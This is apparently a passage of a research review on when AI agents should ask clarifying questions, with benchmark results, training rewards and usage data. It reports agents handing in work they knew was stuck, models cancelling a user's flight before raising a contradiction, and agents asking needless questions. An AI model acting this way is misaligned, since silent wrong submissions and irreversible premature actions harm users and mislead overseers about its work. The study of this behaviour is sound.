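In tasks that used online tools, telling the agent the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as telling it at the start, but telling it at 70% was useless. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models assumed a different format. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five steps. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format. Information about missing inputs lost its value more slowly, partly because an agent can search the database to find out, for example, which table holds the customer records.

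According to the paper's summary, any answer that comes after the halfway point is worse for the agent than no answer. The coding results contradict this. Agents that learned about a missing constraint 90% of the way through the task succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned about it. The largest drop below the success rate with no answer was for missing inputs in tasks with online tools, from 0.33 to 0.25, or about two successes across 28 combinations of model and task.

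The best-known result also rests on small numbers. The fall from 0.78 to 0.39 for goals means seven successes out of 18 instead of 14. That is still a big change, but it comes from short jobs of 6 to 20 steps, and the office tasks showed no comparable drop. The office tasks were so hard that, when the goal was the piece of information in question, even agents with full instructions succeeded only 20% of the time, so timing could make little difference.

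The coding figures probably make late answers look too good, because some of those answers came early. Some repairs took only one step with full instructions, so the answer timed for 90% of the usual number of steps arrived at the first step, as did all the others. An agent with incomplete instructions may also take more steps than usual, and then that answer arrives less than 90% of the way through its run.

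All these figures describe cases where the agent is given information without having to do anything. An agent that has to ask might not notice that information is missing, or might ask about the wrong thing, so the researchers treat the figures as upper limits on what asking could achieve.

### Counting the work already done

The paper explains the decline with a simple bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

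VoI(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t) is the *commitment*, the share of the steps so far that depend on the answer. If half the steps depend on the answer, it can be worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. The paper predicts that commitment grows quickly when the agent doesn't know the goal, because the goal shapes every later step, and more slowly when the agent is missing an input.

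Alice's answer about the filling is worth 3 points at the start. Suppose the robot makes the crust in four steps. None of them depends on the filling, so C is 0 and the limit stays at 3. If the robot then peels and slices some apples, two of its six steps so far depend on the filling, and the limit falls to 2.

But the bound assumes that nobody can undo the committed steps. If Alice wants cherry, the robot can put the apples aside and lose only the 0.3 points for the delay, so her answer is still worth 2.85, which is above the bound. Once the robot has filled the crust with apples and baked it, the bound is too high. It is about 1.9, because three of the robot's eight steps depended on the filling, but her answer is now worth nothing. The value of her answer depends more on how hard the steps are to undo than on how many there are.

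The researchers also counted wasted steps, which the agent took before the message but not when it had full instructions. In the office tasks, none of the steps before the 10% message were wasted, and only 22% of those before the 90% message were. The agent had to take the first steps in these tasks, such as opening a browser and going to the right page, whatever the answer was. With online tools, 38% of the steps before the 10% message were already wasted. These figures overstate the waste a little, because some of the extra steps taught the agent something useful.

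### How often agents ask

In a separate part of the study, agents could ask a simulated user for what was missing. They were told in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the question tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The researchers conclude that the models ask too late, at least about goals. But all these sessions used office tasks, where the main experiment had found no reliable effect of timing on missing goals. The evidence that 43% is too late comes mostly from the online-tool jobs. Asking more often also wasn't associated with better results. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

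The same models behave quite differently in *LHAW* (2026), the study that produced the tasks for the timing experiment. Pu, Lee and colleagues made 285 tasks by removing one or two pieces of information from complete instructions, then ran agents on them to see whether the gaps mattered. Some gaps made every attempt fail, some led to varying results, and some did no harm because the agents could work out what was missing. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question, and how many percentage points its success rate rose when it could ask.

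| Model | Online tools: asked | Gain | Office work: asked | Gain | Coding: asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 87% | 6.5 | 81% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 79% | 5.9 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 32% | 4.2 | 0% | −1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of the office runs here, but in only 23% of the sessions in the timing study, which used tasks from the same benchmark. How often a model asks depends on the instructions, the selection of tasks and the kind of work, so a designer can't look up a single rate for it. Coding agents in particular seem inclined to fill in missing information themselves instead of asking.

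Neither Claude's nor GPT-5.2's policy for asking questions is best everywhere. On tasks with online tools, Claude gained as much as GPT-5.2 from fewer than half as many questions. In coding, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking and Claude gained nothing, though Claude had the higher score when neither asked.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent would take the user's time into account. They added a sentence or two about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and did 300 runs of the online-tool jobs with each version of the instructions.

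| What the instructions said about the user | Questions | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The score here includes partial progress. When the instructions described a very busy user, Claude asked 62 fewer questions than with no description and lost 6.6 points. When they described a waiting user, it asked 80 more and gained 2.3. Each added question gained about a quarter as many points as each omitted question lost, so Claude had some idea of which questions to leave out. But the test shows only that Claude can follow a policy about interruptions, not that it would choose a sensible one, because the instructions also told it how to behave.

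A language model judged the agents' questions, and the most common fault it found was packing several questions into one message. A person who dislikes interruptions may prefer that. The judge also found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent has to notice a gap in a task before it can ask about it, and some gaps aren't visible in the instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around this problem, half coding and half database queries. Each has three to five gaps, and the agent must resolve them all to succeed. For example, a user wants to count "quick pit stops" in a database of motor races, but nothing in the instructions or the database defines "quick".

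The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question is about one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing information. Otherwise, the colleague replies only that the question is irrelevant. The table shows results for three models, where success again means succeeding at least once in three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
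|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

The models could do the work but didn't find out enough to do it correctly. GPT-5.4 usually didn't notice that anything was missing and carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude noticed more often, but in 45% of the failures where it departed from what the user wanted, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck and handed in the work anyway.

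Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the written instructions but no access to the database. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. The researchers had chosen gaps that would come up during the work, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary requests. But where such gaps exist, an agent that has to ask all its questions at the start will miss most of them. An agent could instead explore first and still ask before changing anything.

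The benchmark combines the last two columns into one score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, would score 14.5%. The score penalises irrelevant questions, but like information gain, it counts every gap equally, however serious the mistake it could lead to. It also ignores timing, so a question asked just before the agent hands in its work counts as much as one asked early enough to save hours of work.

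Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%, while GPT-5.4 had 9.7%. These appear to be success rates over both kinds of task, so the best models now solve most tasks that require them to ask.

Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% in the ranking but 24% in the page's older commentary, so some of the rise may come from changes to the test. Every agent also receives instructions to ask a knowledgeable colleague when it can't resolve something. If the ranking counts only success, a model could rank high while asking many needless questions.

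### The same model in a different program

People mostly use these models through coding programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which add their own tools and instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four such programs on HiL-Bench tasks in May 2026 and found that all four rarely asked questions with their default settings. Three have a built-in tool for asking questions, but some of the programs strongly discourage or block its use once the agent moves from planning to doing the work.

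The researchers then added instructions on when and how to ask, and a second question tool without those restrictions. Codex, running GPT-5.5, then solved 53% of the tasks, up from 7%, and asked 4.7 questions, up from about 0.5. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%.

Codex responded to a blunt warning that it must ask or it would fail. Claude Code barely responded to that warning, but did better when its instructions forbade inferring answers from the existing code. The benchmark is designed so that the code never contains the missing information. In ordinary work, inferring an answer from the code is often right and spares the user a question, so instructions that work well on the benchmark could make an assistant annoy users with unnecessary questions elsewhere.

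### Doing the irreversible part first

Asking late matters most when the agent has already done something it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change that means the agent should stop, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two sources that disagree. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses gets 0.

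Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should have acted and 59% of the time when they should have stopped. Asking for clarification and refusing both counted as stopping, so the scores measure how well the models held back when they should have, more than how well they asked.

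In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models pointed this out only after cancelling the flight, which left the user without one. They should have raised the contradiction before cancelling. Looking up the available seats would have been safe whatever the user meant.

Other agents had the evidence and ignored it. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already shown it to the agent, so more exploration wouldn't have helped in those cases.

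The models were also no more careful when a mistake would change something, such as by deleting a file, and so do more harm. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for a report.

### Training agents to ask

Most training rewards a model for finishing tasks, so a model that guesses correctly gets as much reward as one that asks a good question. Several groups have tried rewarding questions directly. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by giving it 0.3 points for each question that concerned a gap and deducting 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. The model also got up to 1 point at the end, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Without that final reward, a question raised the model's score on average if it had more than a 25% chance of concerning a gap.

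After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more of the 30 tasks kept back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in coding tasks, and vice versa. So it seems to have learned something general about recognising what it couldn't find out by itself, though 30 tasks is a small test.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that trains a model to answer questions about documents and tables. For instance, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. CIGAsk gives one reward for the decision to ask a clarifying question and another for the quality of that question.

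For the decision to ask, the model gets these rewards:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

For the quality of the question, a second copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

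If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69, and the model gets 0.3 times that. The model gets nothing for a vague question that draws a useless reply. The copy stays fixed so that the standard doesn't shift as the model learns.

Before training with CIGAsk, the model never asked. When the researchers instead let an untrained version choose between asking and answering, it asked a question on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones, so it asked at the wrong times. After training, the version with 7 billion parameters asked on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. The quality of its answers rose from 0.58 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

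Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so even a 26% rate of asking about clear requests produces many needless questions. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would query about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three-fifths of its questions would be needless. The rewards penalize needless and missed questions equally, but how bad each is for a real user would depend on the stakes and on how busy they were.

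CIGAsk deals with single requests, so it doesn't teach a model when to ask during a longer job. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to watch a customer-service agent and decide after each tool call whether to ask the customer a question. The small model earned a reward when the reply made the customer's true goal more probable.

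Success rose by an average of 3.7% across five agents, with only 0.3 extra steps. In one set of tests, the trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent's success rate was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% when it asked no questions. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model rated as good, the success rate fell to 13.2%, which suggests that questions that look sensible don't always help the agent finish the task.

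All these rewards depend on knowing the right answer during training and on simulated users who reply immediately and correctly. A real person might take an hour to reply, and an agent trained this way has had no practice at finding other work in the meantime.

### What happens in everyday use

Records of actual use show agents asking more often than the benchmarks suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

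Not all of its stops were about what the user wanted. These were the most common reasons, as classified by Claude itself:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

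This may partly explain why the same program looked so reluctant to ask in the HiL-Bench tests. Those tests count only questions about particular missing facts, which are closest to the 13% in the third row. Offering the user two approaches is also a way of asking what they want, but it wouldn't fill a gap the agent hadn't noticed.

When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first, though in other cases letting it start and then correcting it may have taken less effort. Anthropic points out that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the figures don't measure how often it does.

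Experienced users seem to prefer correcting an agent to answering its questions. New users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This approach makes sense for work that is easy to undo, as most code is. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a 100-step job would include almost one irreversible action on average, and an agent should be most ready to ask before taking it.

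Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Claude Code's settings also affect when it asks. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry describes it as most like a simple chatbot in planning mode. With automatic approval on, it takes many steps without the user's consent and asks for clarification as needed.

A planning stage suits questions about the goal, which lost their value fastest in the online-tool jobs, but not questions like the one about quick pit stops if the agent hasn't yet looked at the data. For those, the agent has to be able to ask again once it is working, which some of the programs in the HiL-Dynamics tests discouraged or prevented. Trinh and colleagues consider teaching agents to mix exploring, planning, asking and doing in a single run an important task for future research.
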